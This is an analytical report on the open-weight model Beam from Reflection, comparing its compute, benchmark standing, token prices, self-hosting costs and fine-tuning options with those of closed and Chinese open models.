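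DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses 16 billion active parameters when it generates text, so by Reflection's formula Beam does about 1.5 times as much computation per generated token. Beam would have to generate 32% fewer tokens to match DeepSeek's total computation for generating text. When reading a prompt, DeepSeek's model uses only 8 billion active parameters, about a third as many as Beam, and agents do a lot of reading. It also beats Beam on most of the coding and agent tests for which Reflection published both models' scores. Beam's advantage is its smaller total size, 501 billion parameters against 748 billion.

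Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favorably with V4.1 Flash, citing a statement by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026) reproduces. The firm had early access to Beam and wrote on 5 October that "early indicators" suggested it would be among the most token-efficient open models for its level of intelligence. The statement is useful outside support for the general claim about tokens, but it contains no token counts, does not mention DeepSeek and predates the release of the weights. It also judges Beam's efficiency relative to its intelligence, and FutureSearch noted that Beam ranked only tenth among open-weight models on the firm's combined index.

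GLM-5.2 was also becoming an outdated target. Its successor, GLM-5.3, is the same size and does better on nearly every test for which Reflection's technical report gives both models' scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index on 27 October, GLM-5.3 and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led the open-weight models that people could download.

Marshall calculated that Meta's Muse Spark Open takes about 1.8 times as much compute per token as Beam. Meta had not published how many tokens the model uses per task, so the two models' compute per task can't be compared.

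None of these comparisons includes a closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how many active parameters their flagship models have, so outsiders cannot apply Reflection's formula to them. Their customers would need to run the same tasks on Beam and on their current model, then compare the bills and success rates. Beam could be three times as efficient as GLM-5.2 and still save them little if the closed model finishes the job in fewer attempts than Beam.

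### What Reflection released

Beam's Apache 2.0 licence also lets companies of any size resell the model without paying Reflection or asking its permission. Anyone who passes it on must include the licence and mark any files they have changed.

Reflection published the weights in three formats. Two are compressed and store some or all of the large blocks of weights with fewer bits. The figures below are Reflection's own, and the last column gives each version's median benchmark score relative to the uncompressed version.

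| Format | Size of weights | B300 chips needed for a million-token context | Relative score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 (uncompressed, 16 bits) | 934 GiB | 8 | 100% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 469 GiB | 4 | 99.9% |
| NVFP4 (4 bits, experts only) | about 274 GiB | 4 | 99.0% |

The smallest version appears to perform almost as well as the uncompressed model. It scored lower on 16 of 22 benchmarks, but the average loss was less than half a percentage point. For most buyers, that would be a small loss in exchange for a model that takes up less than a third of the memory.

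The release also includes a small 1.93-billion-parameter companion model that predicts several tokens ahead. Beam checks these predictions together and keeps those that pass. In Reflection's tests, this made Beam produce text 1.9 to 3 times as fast without changing its quality. This lowers the operator's cost per token but doesn't change the number of tokens.

Developers get fine-tuning recipes, according to Deutscher, and Mirror CLI, a command-line harness. A harness is the program that carries out a model's commands and returns the results. Programmers can therefore try Beam as a coding agent without building a harness themselves, although Mirror CLI still has to compete with established products such as Claude Code.

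## How far Beam trails the closed models

Olson predicted in Axios that Beam would lag the best American models at first and compete with the best Chinese open-weight ones. Beam does lag the American models, by a wide margin, but the prediction about the Chinese models was too generous. Beam is roughly level with GLM-5.2, which several newer Chinese models had already overtaken when Beam came out.

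### Reflection's own scores

Pogorelec reported Beam's results on two tests from Reflection's October announcement. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, a model must complete tasks by typing commands on a command line. Beam scored 80.1, just behind GLM-5.2 at 81.0 and well behind Kimi K3 at 88.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 90.6. On DeepSWE 1.1, which tests software engineering, Beam scored 44.4, compared with 44.0 for GLM-5.2 and 74.2 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

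Beam fails slightly more than twice as often as DeepSeek on both tests, although the gap between their scores looks much smaller on the first test than on the second. A company that has to find and repair every failure would notice the difference in failure rates even on Terminal-Bench, where Beam's score looks respectable.

Reflection took its competitors' scores from Artificial Analysis and another firm, DataCurve, so the models may not have run under identical conditions. That could easily explain the one-point gap between Beam and GLM-5.2, so the two are effectively tied, but it could hardly explain a gap of 30 points.

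Terminal-Bench 2.1 is also of little use for judging the closed models. DeepSeek already scores above 90, so no model can beat it by ten points, however much more capable it is. A buyer needs harder tests to see how far ahead OpenAI and Anthropic are.

### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on open and closed models and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. According to the methodology that Artificial Analysis publishes, version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine tests:

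| Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce files for simulated business projects that last several weeks |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Complete office workflows across simulated apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change the code of open-source projects to a standard their maintainers would accept |
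| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete tasks on a command line |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out scientific research tasks on a command line |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | Solve difficult physics problems |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer factual questions correctly, without making up answers |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer very hard reasoning and knowledge questions |

Mostly correct work can score zero on both benchmarks. A FrontierCode attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check, and an AutomationBench attempt scores zero if it breaks a rule, such as changing something the model was supposed to leave alone.

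Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, puts Beam at 18. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts Anthropic's flagship at 65, the highest score of any model. The table below adds other models' scores on version 5, including those from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Some scores date from version 5's launch in October and others from its first minor revision.

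| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | Open | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October update) | DeepSeek | Open | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open | 32 |
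| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | Open | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | Open | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Open | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | Open | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | Open | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | Open | 14 |

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked second on the index in November. It must therefore have scored between 58 and 65, at least 40 points more than Beam. Google has also released stronger versions of Gemini 4 since Argon.

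Nine other developers, seven of them Chinese, had an open-weight model that scored higher than Beam. By this measure, Beam is 28 points behind the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 19 points behind the best closed model, Fable 5.2.

### Why Beam has two scores

In its forecast for Reflection, FutureSearch gave Beam 30 points, 16 fewer than MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open-weight model at the time. These scores differ from those in the table, almost certainly because they come from version 4.3 of the index, which Artificial Analysis replaced eleven days after Reflection released Beam's weights.

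GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis. Its lead over Beam was about 23 points on the old version and is 39 points on the new one. The tests changed between versions, while the models probably changed little. Artificial Analysis dropped three tests, added harder ones and removed questions that most models could already answer. Private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, so developers have fewer chances to train on the material, deliberately or by accident.

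Open models in general did worse on the new version. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 with the switch. MiMo-V2.6-Pro fell from 46 to 30 and lost its lead. The published results do not show how much of this came from harder tasks and how much from private ones. Either way, the new version is more relevant to a company with difficult work that no developer has seen, though the old one may be a better guide to routine work.

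### What 47 points means

Artificial Analysis picks tasks that separate the leading models, which sorting customer email, for example, would not do. A score of 18 therefore does not mean that Beam would fail 82% of the tasks a business gave it.

The 47-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Beam shows that Beam's weakness is broad. The nine tests fall into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge), each worth 25% of the total. Even if Fable 5.2 had a perfect score in coding and Beam scored zero, coding would account for only 25 points of the gap, and the other 22 would have to come from the other categories.

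What a point means for a single task depends on the test. FrontierCode has a weight of 15%, so a model that earns full marks on ten more tasks in every hundred gains 1.5 points on the index. AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, and Artificial Analysis converts every 200 Elo points into 10 points on the test. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a lead of *d* Elo points wins a comparison with probability

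1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A model with a 200-point Elo lead would win about 76% of comparisons. If the two models were as far apart on AA-Briefcase as on the whole index, Fable 5.2 would lead by 940 points and win more than 99% of the time. These percentages are approximate because Artificial Analysis fits its ratings with a modified formula.

A model's total score can also hide large differences between kinds of work. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, broke down Mistral Large 4's score of 26 into about 41 for knowledge work, 32 for general knowledge, 19 for coding and 13 for science. A buyer who wanted help with business documents would find that model much better than its total suggests. Beam may have a similar profile, although Reflection trained it mainly for coding and agent work.

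The strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows the same pattern when compared with closed models. Artificial Analysis publishes indexes for six business fields. In strategy and operations, Kimi trailed Fable 5.2 by 9 points, 58 to 67. In engineering, which draws on the coding and science tests, it trailed by 22 points, 51 to 73. That is bad news for Beam, because Reflection built it for work in which even the best open model is far behind.

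Some tests are so hard that they hardly distinguish Beam from its competitors. In one set of results published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for AI tax agents, Beam scored 1.2%, while Thinking Machines Lab's first Inkling model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.4%. That difference is too small to guide a choice between these models, but the results suggest that some professional work is beyond all of them.

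Beam also spent much less time on each task in the index, taking 1.9 minutes per task compared with 30.1 for GLM-5.3 and 44.1 for Fable 5.2. At the speeds Artificial Analysis measured, those times work out to about 34,000 tokens per task for Beam and 119,000 for GLM-5.3. This supports Reflection's claim that Beam uses few tokens, but Beam might have scored higher if it had worked longer.

### The lag in months

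The best available estimate is that Beam was about ten months behind OpenAI when Reflection released it in October 2026. This assumes that Beam is level with GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

An outside comparison suggests that Beam is close to GLM-5.2 but may be slightly weaker. In August, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B was one point behind GLM-5.2 on the version of the index then in use. On the current version, the Qwen model is two points ahead of Beam. It has only 27 billion parameters in total and would fit on one B300 chip, while the uncompressed Beam needs eight.

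The lag in coding is probably longer than ten months. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on software engineering problems that CAISI had written itself, which the model could not have seen in training, and found it significantly weaker than the earlier Opus 4.6. If Beam matches GLM-5.2 in coding, as Reflection claims, it is probably weaker than Opus 4.6 too.

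Beam may have some easy improvement left. Pogorelec reported that its scores were still rising when Reflection ended the reinforcement learning run. But the closed models are improving too. Fable 5.2 came out in November, within weeks of Beam's release, and raised the top score on the index from 58 to at least 65.

### Other American open models

The case for Beam relies partly on buyers who want an American model, so its rank among American open models matters as much as its overall rank. Inkling 2 Small, an American open model from Thinking Machines Lab, scored 31 to Beam's 18 with fewer active parameters (17 billion to Beam's 23 billion). Beam beat the Nvidia model on the list, but that model is about a quarter of Beam's size.

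Meta's Muse Spark Open is larger than Beam, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Its weights take up about 63% more memory than Beam's at the same precision. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model to date. Marshall reported that, by the two companies' own scores, neither it nor Beam matches the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Beam's clearest advantage over Muse Spark Open is its licence. Larger companies need Meta's agreement to sell access to Muse Spark Open, so Meta keeps some control over who can compete to host it. Reflection has given up that control over Beam. But a bank that runs Muse Spark Open on its own servers for its own staff is not selling access, so it has much less reason to prefer Beam's terms. The requirement to display Meta's model name would matter mainly to companies that build products for others.

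### Whether good enough is enough

Marshall said Reflection is betting that once a model's performance is competitive, enterprises will care more about how many tokens it takes to do a task. Antonoglou pointed out that the models generating the most tokens on OpenRouter are about Beam's size. Developers use these mid-sized models, which he called workhorses, for everyday jobs.

Even people who study the most capable models accept part of this. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, publishes the GDPx benchmark for fields in which the best models are most valuable. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) wrote that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". OpenAI evidently also expects many customers to be satisfied with less than its model's best, since GPT-6 Astra uses medium effort by default, at which it scores 52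 instead of 57.

If Beam is about as capable as GPT-5.2, it is comparable to models that businesses were already paying for at the start of 2026. Many of the tasks they bought those models for have presumably not become harder, so a model of that standard could still do them.

But Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, and Azhar found that most of its revenue came from recent models. Customers may move to new models partly because switching is easy, but if last year's capability were enough for most of what they buy, more of them would presumably have stayed with older models.

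The case for paying more for the best model is strongest for long tasks. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that buyers want the most completed work per dollar, and that retrying with a weaker model is less useful than it seems because a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again. Long tasks also give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose that every step has to be right and that a model gets each one right with probability *q*. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *q*ⁿ. With invented success rates of 99.5% and 99% per step, the results are:

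| Steps in the task | Better model finishes | Weaker model finishes | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| 100 | 61% | 37% | 24 |
| 500 | 8.2% | 0.7% | 7.5 |

A difference of half a percentage point in the success rate per step matters little on a short task. Over 100 steps, it can mean that one model usually succeeds and the other usually fails. At 500 steps, neither model is much use. Real agents can notice and correct their mistakes, so the decline is less steep than this, but a better model is likely to be better at noticing them too.

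Both views can therefore be right about different work. A weaker model suits short tasks whose results are easy to check, but not long tasks that nobody supervises closely. This is a problem for Beam, because Reflection designed it for the long tasks. SemiAnalysis lists software engineering, finance and quantitative trading among the fields where the best models matter most. The last two are the businesses of the hedge funds and trading firms that Olson described as keen on Reflection's AI factory.

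Other models are also adequate for the short tasks. A company willing to use a Chinese model has several better options, and one that wants an American open model can use Inkling 2 Small. A company can also stay with OpenAI and lower the effort setting. At its lowest setting, GPT-6 Astra takes 3.1 minutes per task on the index and scores 43, 25 points more than Beam. That company would switch to Beam only if Beam were much cheaper or if it cared about holding the weights.

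## What it costs to run Beam instead of buying tokens

Beam costs far less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, but probably more per token than their smallest ones. This weakens the October argument, because a customer satisfied with Beam's quality may also be satisfied with a small closed model.

A company can run Beam on its own hardware, run it on rented GPUs, or buy tokens from an inference provider. OpenAI and Anthropic lose the same revenue in all three cases, so the threat to them depends on the cheapest option, which for most companies is an inference provider.

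### Token prices

When Reflection released the weights, it had not yet set a price for its own hosted version, which was free during a public beta. Marshall reported that partners such as the inference provider Baseten would set their own prices.

Another provider, Together AI, probably charges $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for Beam. Vercel's *Together AI models* lists these prices without naming the model, but the entry matches Beam's release date, 16 October, and its million-token context. The list's dates seem reliable, because the entry for the previous day matches both the release date and the price of Muse Spark Open.

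The table below compares that price with others from October and November, except GLM-5.2's, which is from July. Most come from *Model pricing*, the reseller Octavus' list of the rates it passes on to customers. Claude Fable 5.2's price comes from OpenRouter's *Models*, and GLM-5.2's is Together AI's, as quoted in Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026). The last column gives the cost of a hypothetical job in which an agent reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000, with no discount for repeated input.

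| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $3.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $2.40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | $1.20 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.60 |
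| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $0.37 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | $1.36 | $4.18 | $0.36 |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | $1.25 | $4.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | $0.60 | $2.40 | $0.17 |
| Beam (probable price) | Open | $0.40 | $1.20 | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.03 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.03 |

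If all the models used the same number of tokens, the job would cost about 1/23 as much on Beam as on Fable 5.2, about a sixth as much as on Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, and about 3.5 times as much as on Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna.

At least one of the small closed models is probably not much weaker than Beam, so it could threaten Beam. In August, Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.6 Luna, at its highest effort setting, had the same Intelligence Index score as Qwen 3.8 27B, the small Alibaba model that now scores two points more than Beam. GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, which matches or undercuts Beam's probable price. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs even less and is presumably no worse.

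Beam could still cost less per task because Reflection trained it to use few tokens. For the job in the table, GPT-6 Luna would have to use about 3.5 times as many tokens as Beam before it cost more. That is possible at high effort settings, since models differ a lot in how many tokens they use. A buyer would have to test both models to know which costs less.

Open models used to have a clearer price advantage. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) found that three leading open models were comparable in intelligence to the top closed models and cost between a sixth and a half as much. Since then, the closed companies' small models have become much cheaper. Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5.

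Customers who can wait for results pay even less. Anthropic charges half price for Fable 5.2 in batch mode. Doubleword, an inference provider, advertises discounts of up to 50% for background work and up to 80% for batches that take about 24 hours.

### Cost per task from one provider

Artificial Analysis' *Baseten* compares the cost of using the models that Baseten sells, including the 4-bit version of Beam. The costs and times below are averages per Intelligence Index task.

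| Model on Baseten | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | $3.26 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October update) | 32 | $0.81 | 10.6 |
| The same DeepSeek model, fast service | 32 | $4.86 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | $3.45 | 13.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28 | $1.39 | 23.6 |
| Muse Spark Open | 25 | $1.77 | 4.4 |
| Beam (4-bit) | 18 | $0.45 | 1.2 |
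| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 14 | $0.31 | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | 4 | $0.24 | 5.2 |

These results are the best evidence for Reflection's claim about costs. Beam's cost per task was a quarter of Muse Spark Open's and about an eighth of GLM-5.3's. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has almost the same token prices as Beam on the earlier list, but it cost 80% more per task on Baseten. It also scored 14 points higher, so some of the extra tokens it used presumably improved its results.

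Beam's advantage is largest when speed matters. DeepSeek's fast service took about twice as long per task as Beam and cost nearly 11 times as much. A programmer waiting for an answer might reasonably prefer Beam's worse answer after a minute to DeepSeek's better one after ten. But small closed models are quick too. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, GPT-6 Luna was the fastest, at half a minute per task on low effort, followed by GPT-6.1 Terra and then Beam.

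Most of the 45 cents Beam costs per task probably goes to input tokens. Beam generates about 34,000 output tokens per task, which would cost 4 cents at Together AI's probable price and only 14 cents even at Muse Spark Open's much higher output price. The penalty on tokens reduces input only indirectly.

### Fitting Beam into memory

A company that hosts Beam itself needs enough GPU memory to hold all the weights, about 1,002 GB at 16 bits per weight or 501 GB at 8 bits.

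A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory. It can hold the 8-bit version with 139 GB to spare, but the 16-bit version would need a second server of the same size.

The spare memory holds the model's stored work on each conversation. At an illustrative 40 kilobytes per token, the 139 GB would be enough for about 3.5 million tokens, or 35 agents with 100,000 tokens each. Space for more conversations makes each token cheaper, because one pass through the weights can produce the next token for many users at once. A server with barely enough memory for the weights could run Beam, but each token would cost much more.

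Beam costs less per hour to run on newer chips. Baseten's *Pricing built for growth* lists Nvidia's 80 GB H100 at about $6.50 an hour and the newer 180 GB B200 at about $9.98. Four B200s would hold the 8-bit version of Beam with 219 GB to spare and cost about $40 an hour, compared with $52 for eight H100s.

Some open models need much more hardware than Beam, and others need much less. *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026), Digital Matters' guide for companies considering that model, says it needs an eight-GPU server with more than 1 TB of memory. Qwen 3.8 27B can run on a single H100, which costs about $4,700 a month at Baseten's rate, compared with $38,000 for the eight that Beam needs. At high volumes, the difference in cost per token would be smaller, since Qwen and Beam do a similar amount of computation for each token. But a company with only a few users would pay eight times as much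 to host Beam, which has a slightly lower index score than Qwen.

### The break-even volume

Self-hosting saves money once the company uses enough tokens to cover the fixed cost of the hardware:

break-even tokens per month = monthly fixed cost ÷ API price per token

As an illustration, take eight GPUs at $3 an hour each. A month has about 730 hours, so they cost

8 × $3 × 730 = $17,520 a month.

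Compared with an API that charges an average of $2 per million tokens, the company breaks even at 8.76 billion tokens a month. The server would have to process about 3,300 tokens per second, day and night, to reach that volume.

An average of $2 is in the range of a mid-priced closed model such as Sonnet 5.5, so this calculation suits a company deciding whether to leave Anthropic (assuming that both models use the same number of tokens). But a company that has already chosen Beam can also buy it from a provider, and that is a much tougher comparison for self-hosting. Artificial Analysis averages token prices by assuming that 70% of tokens are repeated input that the server has stored, 20% are new input and 10% are output. The Together AI price that is probably Beam's includes a rate of 4 cents per million for stored input, so the average is

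0.7 × $0.04 + 0.2 × $0.40 + 0.1 × $1.20 = $0.228 per million tokens.

The table shows how much the break-even point depends on the choice of alternative.

| Hardware | Monthly cost | Break-even at $2 per million | Break-even at $0.228 per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 GPUs at $3 an hour (illustration) | $17,520 | 8.8 billion tokens (3,300 a second) | 77 billion (29,000 a second) |
| 4 B200s at Baseten's rate | $29,100 | 14.6 billion (5,500 a second) | 128 billion (49,000 a second) |
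| 8 H100s at Baseten's rate | $38,000 | 19.0 billion (7,200 a second) | 166 billion (63,000 a second) |

Beam can probably reach 3,300 tokens a second on eight GPUs, or about 420 per GPU. Nvidia reports more than 4,000 tokens a second per GPU for an Alibaba model with 95 billion active parameters, about four times as many as Beam has. Nvidia measured this on a rack of its newer GB300 chips. An eight-GPU server with older chips would be slower, but Beam needs only about a tenth of that speed per GPU. Keeping the server busy is harder. If each user receives about 130 tokens a second, the speed Vercel lists for the model that is probably Beam, the server needs about 25 requests in progress at every moment of the month to sustain 3,300 tokens a second.

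The higher figures in the last column are easier to reach than they look, because 70% of those tokens are stored input that needs little new computation. Four B200s would still have to process about 3,600 other tokens per second each. Nvidia reports a rate close to this for its newer chips, though with a much larger model. A well-run server might manage this at full load, but with little margin for quiet periods.

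This is roughly what we would expect if competition keeps providers' prices close to their costs. A company running Beam itself can match those prices only if it pays as little for similar chips and uses them about as heavily.

### Idle time, staff and spare servers

Few companies can keep a server as busy as a provider can. If all of a company's work arrives during a 40-hour week, its server is idle 76% of the time. The server then has to process 14,000 tokens a second during working hours, instead of 3,300 around the clock, to reach the first break-even point.

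A company also needs people to run the server and probably a second server in case the first fails. Suppose it rents two servers at the illustrative rate and spends $10,000 a month on part of an engineer's time:

2 × $17,520 + $10,000 = $45,040 a month.

If a provider charges $2 per million tokens, the company now needs to process 22.5 billion tokens a month to break even, 2.6 times as many as before. To do that in 40-hour weeks, the two servers together must process about 36,000 tokens a second. If the provider charges $0.228 per million, the company would need to process nearly 200 billion tokens a month.

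Baseten rents GPUs by the minute, which reduces the cost of idle time. A company could run eight H100s for 40 hours a week and pay about $9,000 a month, instead of $38,000 to run them around the clock. But it would have no model outside those hours and would have to load about 500 GB of weights each time it started the server.

Buying hardware is cheaper than renting it only if it runs much of the time. If an eight-GPU server costs $400,000, lasts four years and uses 10 kilowatts of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it costs about $9,100 a month, before staff and space. Renting eight GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour would cost the same after about 380 hours, just over half the month. At Baseten's H100 rate, owning would be cheaper above about 40 hours of use a week. The server's price and power use are assumptions, and a buyer would need actual quotes.

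Better chips could also make an owner's server obsolete. Nvidia's *What is the current cloud accelerator pricing landscape for LLM inference* says that providers cut their costs to as little as a tenth when they moved from its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia sells both, so its best case may be overstated. But even a threefold improvement would let providers cut their prices well below the owner's costs while the owner was still paying for the old server.

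Self-hosting Beam to save money suits companies with a very large, steady volume of work. Others might accept the extra cost to keep control of their data. Beam could hurt OpenAI and Anthropic even if both groups are small, because companies don't need their own hardware to use Beam; they can buy access from a provider.

### The cost of failures

None of these prices allows for tasks that the model gets wrong. Suppose that a company checks every result and tries again until the task succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts is 1 ÷ success rate, and

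cost per success = (cost per attempt + checking cost) ÷ success rate.

In a hypothetical comparison, the stronger model costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while the cheaper one costs $0.20 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Stronger model, cost per success | Cheaper model, cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $1.11 | $0.33 |
| $0.50 | $1.67 | $1.17 |
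| $1.40 | $2.67 | $2.67 |
| $5.00 | $6.67 | $8.67 |
| $10.00 | $12.22 | $17.00 |

The cheaper model saves money only if each check costs less than $1.40. If the person checking costs the company $60 an hour, that is 84 seconds of work. A programmer whose software tests run automatically may need less time than that, but a lawyer reading a contract will need far more.

Lower model prices reduce how much a company can spend on each check before the cheaper model stops saving money. If both models' prices fell by 90%, that limit would be 14 cents, or about eight seconds of the same person's time. When model fees are tiny, a company is mostly paying people to look at failed attempts, so it should usually choose the model that fails less often. Falling prices across the industry therefore make Beam's low price less valuable.

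The formula also favors the weaker model. It assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, although PitchBook argued that a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again. It also assumes that the checker detects every failure.

Baseten's figures allow a rough comparison of real models on hard tasks if we treat the Intelligence Index score as a success rate, which it is not. On that basis, Beam costs less per success than Muse Spark Open as long as a check costs less than $2.94. The limit is $1.29 against Kimi K3.1 Pro and about one cent against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose higher score almost exactly offsets its higher cost per task.

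## Whether a company's own data can close the gap

Olson's "certain situations" do arise when a company has plenty of material on one kind of work and can reliably tell good results from bad ones. Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal databases and owns the Reuters news agency, and Cursor each trained an open-weight model until it roughly matched strong closed models on their own kind of work. But neither company started from Beam, both employed specialists, and in law an open model without such training did almost as well.

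### Ways to use the data

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged. A company splits its documents into passages and builds a search index of them. When an employee asks a question, software finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. This works through any API, so it gives Beam no advantage over Claude or OpenAI's models. Beam's million-token context can hold many documents, but Turing Post notes that the model is text-only, so the company would first have to convert scans and charts to text.

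In supervised fine-tuning, the company collects examples of requests with good answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. This suits work with a fixed format or house style, but the model also learns any mistakes in the examples.

Adjusting all 501 billion of Beam's weights would take a lot of hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes them and trains a small add-on. For each block of weights *W* that it adapts, the model uses

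*W*′ = *W* + *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are two thin blocks whose product is a correction the same size as *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a thickness of 16, *B* and *A* together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The company still has to keep the frozen model in memory, but one copy can serve several add-ons, for example one per department. Fireworks AI's *Own Your AI* advertises this as a hosted service, along with full training of models as large as Kimi K2.5, so a company doesn't need its own GPUs for either.

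The last method is reinforcement learning. Reflection used it to train Beam, and a company can continue it on its own tasks. The company needs a set of tasks, a safe copy of the software the model will work in, and a way to score each attempt. Software companies often already have automated tests. A law firm would have to write down what makes a memo good and find a person or model to grade against that.

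Beam could be relatively cheap to train with reinforcement learning because it does little computation per token and uses few tokens per attempt. Generating attempts takes up much of the time in large reinforcement learning runs, according to Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence*.

A closed-model company can offer fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without releasing its weights by running the training itself. OpenAI did so, and in 2025 it recommended fine-tuning to businesses as the "tailored option", according to the software company Tessl. In May 2026 it began to wind the service down. Active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027, according to an email quoted on OpenAI's developer forum in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. They can use the resulting models until OpenAI retires the underlying ones. The choice of models was already narrow. According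 to a user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning only for versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini.

This helps Beam, because a company that wants to train a recent model on its own data will have one fewer closed alternative. It may also mean that few customers wanted to train models this way. Tessl's explanation is that better general models have reduced the need for fine-tuning. If so, OpenAI has given up little.

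### Thomson Reuters

*Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence. It describes how Thomson Reuters built a model for legal, tax and journalistic work. The company started with Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight Alibaba model somewhat smaller than Beam. It trained the model further on text from these fields, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded good research and accurate citations. Because a model trained on one subject tends to get worse at others, the company mixed in general material and tested for lost abilities throughout.

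The team then gave every model the same prompts and tools. These are average scores in percent:

| Area | Qwen3.5-397B (starting point) | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Journalism (research) | 77.2 | 80.9 | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |

In law, the training closed a five-point gap to Opus 4.8. Thomson improved by 15 points on Harvey's benchmark for legal agents but by only about two points on classifying legal text. The larger gain for agents is encouraging for Beam, which Reflection also built for agent work. But the comparison with Opus leaves out Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it does not show that Thomson matched the most expensive systems.

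Thomson's overall average is a less useful guide. It rose from 73.0 to 78.5, but more than a third of that increase came from a single test of political neutrality, on which Thomson scored 97.3 and the original model 51.5.

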